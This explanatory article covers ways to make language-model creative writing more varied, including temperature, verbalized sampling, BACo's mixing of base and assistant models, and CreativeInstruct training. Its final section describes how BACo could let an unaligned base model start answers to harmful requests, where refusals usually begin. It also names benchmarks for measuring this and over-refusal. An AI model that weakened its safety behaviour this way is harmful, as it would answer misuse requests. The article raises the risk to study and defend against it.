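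Raising the temperature seems to reverse the sharpening that typicality bias causes. In the earlier example, training cubed the probabilities of three continuations. A temperature of 3 takes the cube root, which would restore the original probabilities exactly.

Temperature affects every token, not just those that decide the plot, so a setting high enough to bring the creditor into the story also spoils its sentences. Most tokens in a story leave little room for choice. Suppose the model has written "She took the loaf out of the" and gives "oven" a probability of 0.97, with the remaining 0.03 divided equally among 30 unsuitable words. At a temperature of 3, the probability of "oven" falls to 25%, and the model picks an unsuitable word three times out of four.

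When developers raise the temperature to get more variety, they can limit the loss of quality by excluding the least likely tokens, but some trade-off remains. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites evidence that a higher temperature adds more incoherence than novelty. When Lanchantin and colleagues raised Llama's temperature so that it would invent more varied people, quality fell sharply. In their five-word task, the training method DivPO gave more variety than the original model did at any temperature that matched its quality.

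### Asking for several answers at once

A writer can get more variety from a trained assistant without changing its settings. Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, proposed verbalized sampling. Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, describes it as having the model produce several plausible answers and give a probability for each.

The writer asks for five possible developments after the village eats the ashes, with a probability for each, instead of asking only what happens next. The model might give the confession 0.40 and the creditor 0.05. The writer can pick one, or draw at random using the stated probabilities, and then ask for the full scene. When a model has to give one answer, its most likely answer is the safest choice. Repeating that answer five times would make a poor list, so asking for five pushes the model towards its less usual ideas.

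The probabilities the model states are generated text and may not match how often it would write each scene. Verbalized sampling should also help more with ideas than with prose, because the same assistant still writes the full scene in its usual style. A scene chosen from the list, such as a creditor's arrival, may still be set in golden morning light.

Related kinds of prompting have had limited success. Chung and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for a story very different from its previous ones, and the results were still less varied than those of their trained models. However, developers can combine prompting with training. Song lists verbalized sampling as a way to produce candidate answers for training, and a method such as DivPO works better if those candidates include a good rare answer.

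### Writing with two models

Base models write more varied answers than assistants do, but the answers are often worse. In the paper that compared the two versions of Llama 3 8B, Wang and colleagues also used a base model and its assistant version together to write a single text. Their system, BACo, selects before each word which model will supply it.

One of their better rules works in two steps. If the assistant's most likely next token is punctuation or formatting, the assistant writes it, which keeps the sentences well formed. Otherwise, the choice depends on the probability of the base model's most likely token. If that probability is below a threshold, many continuations are plausible, and the base model writes the next token. If it is above the threshold, the assistant does. After "She took the loaf out of the", the base model would be nearly certain, so the assistant would write "oven".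 After "The first customer that morning was a", the base model might give no word a probability above 8%, so it would write the next word. This concentrates the variety at the points where a story can branch, which a higher temperature can't do. With a higher threshold, the base model writes more of the text.

The researchers tested BACo with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on short requests, dialogue and creative writing. On a combined measure of variety and quality, it scored 21.3% higher than the best method that doesn't retrain the model. The competing methods included higher temperatures, paraphrased requests and having one model write several answers in a row. Human judgements supported the result.

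BACo has to keep two models in memory, though, and it needs a base model, which companies don't always release. The base model also tends to repeat certain ideas, as the experiments with metaphors for time showed, so it can't supply ideas that were improbable before post-training.

### One model that switches between two manners

Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CREATIVEINSTRUCT*, trained a single model to do the switching. They used BACo to write three answers to each of 4,000 writing requests from the Tulu 3 training data, then put one special marker before each passage that came from the base model and another after it. They fine-tuned the assistant on the 12,000 marked answers. The trained model produces the opening marker itself wherever a looser passage seems likely, and the closing marker when it returns to its usual style.

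They tested five models on story writing. To measure differences in plot, they had GPT-5 mini reduce each story to a graph of its characters, places and events, with the names removed. The score for a pair of stories is

number of changes needed to turn one graph into the other / size of the larger graph

Two stories with the same plot but different names would score close to 0. GPT-5 mini estimated these scores and rated each story's relevance to the request from 1 to 5. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences about writing, scored the prose from 1 to 10. The table shows each score before and after the training.

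| Model | Difference in plot | Relevance | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.366 → 0.545 | 3.99 → 3.39 | 5.93 → 6.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.442 → 0.523 | 4.26 → 3.84 | 6.17 → 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.416 → 0.483 | 4.91 → 4.31 | 5.84 → 6.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.453 → 0.498 | 3.36 → 3.02 | 6.56 → 6.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.466 → 0.478 | 4.76 → 4.01 | 7.39 → 6.32 |

Plots became more varied in every model, though only barely in the last. That model has no published base version, so the researchers trained it on text from the older Qwen2.5. Llama's plot score rose by 49%, while the paper's introduction gives a 63% gain in structural diversity.

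Sahu and colleagues say the method doesn't sacrifice quality. The writing scores support this claim for four of the five models, but all five produced stories that were less relevant to the request and lost some coherence. A Llama model trained with creative preference optimization showed the same pattern in their tests, with a plot score of 0.514 but a relevance score of only 3.09. Stories can become more varied partly by drifting from what the writer asked for, which may please someone looking for ideas but annoy someone who has already planned the scene.

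After the training, distinct names also rose from 18% to 37% of all the names Llama used in stories written for the same request. The original Llama began all three of its sample stories about the only person who remembers yesterday with "I woke up to an eerie silence", while the retrained model began each of its three differently.

In the human test, three students with technical backgrounds compared the original and retrained Llama on 50 requests for five-sentence stories. They saw five stories from each model side by side, without knowing which model wrote which set. They judged the retrained model's set more creative in 70.3% of comparisons, and largely agreed with one another. They judged it more varied in 57.4%, but that lead was not statistically significant. They agreed so little on quality that the researchers left those judgements out. The creativity result is promising, but it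 covers only very short stories by one small model. It doesn't show that readers would enjoy any single story more, or that a frontier assistant would improve as much.

The markers themselves seem to help, since all five models wrote less varied and less coherent stories when trained on the same text without them. Surprisingly, the retrained models often outperformed BACo, which had written their training data. In these tests, BACo produced more varied plots than the ordinary assistant in only two of the four models where both could be compared. That is a weaker result than Wang and colleagues' own, perhaps because the tests used different models and a single setting of BACo.

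Companies might want this kind of training because it may also improve a model's mathematics. Sahu and colleagues gave the original and retrained versions of Qwen3 8B the same reinforcement learning on mathematics. The original then scored 43.8% on AMC, a set of competition problems, and the retrained version scored 47.8%. A model that tries more approaches has more chances to find one that works. Lambert's view is that no company will give up mathematics for better prose, but companies might not have to choose if variety improved both.

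### Training on good books

More varied stories can still be badly written, and training on better source material may help. Readers preferred the fine-tuned imitations in Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's contest, which suggests that the flat default style is at least partly reversible.

But the contest tested voice in short passages, not variety across many stories. A model fine-tuned on one novelist might write every scene in that novelist's manner and still send the baker to the priest each time. Imitation also gives the model a clear target, but a writer who wants a new voice has no books in that voice to train it on.

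Training on a wide range of fiction may increase variety, as it did when Chung and colleagues used Reddit stories. But SFT on those stories alone gave the lowest quality scores in their tests, and they needed preference training to raise them. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) similarly begins by training a base model further on creative writing chosen for its range of styles and plots, then uses reinforcement learning to increase diversity. The reasoning is that reinforcement learning can only promote what a model can already write.

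### What happens to safety

DivPO, creative preference optimization and CreativeInstruct all started from finished assistants, and none of them worked by removing safety examples from the training data. Developers can evidently recover a good deal of variety without first undoing safety tuning. Chung and colleagues' experiment suggests that variety can also fall without safety tuning. They trained base models only on Reddit stories and votes, and ordinary preference training still reduced variety in some of them.

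Lanchantin, Chung, Sahu and their colleagues measured variety and quality but not safety, so we can't tell from their results whether the more varied assistants remained as cautious. Ismayilzada and colleagues scored novelty, diversity, surprise, quality and creativity, but none of these measures whether a model has become easier to misuse. Wang and colleagues warn that training for diversity can weaken a model's safety and helpfulness, and present BACo as a way to avoid retraining.

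BACo carries a similar risk, however, because it lets a model with no safety training write part of every answer. The OLMo 3 base model, for example, answered about ten times as many of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench as the finished chat model. If a base model's prediction for the first word of its answer to a harmful request is uncertain, BACo's rule would use the base model for that word, where refusals often start. CreativeInstruct could pick up the same weakness from BACo's text, although its training requests were all about writing.

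A developer could limit the risk by using the looser manner only for requests that are clearly fiction. Running SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench on each model before and after training would be an inexpensive way to check whether it now answers more harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones.
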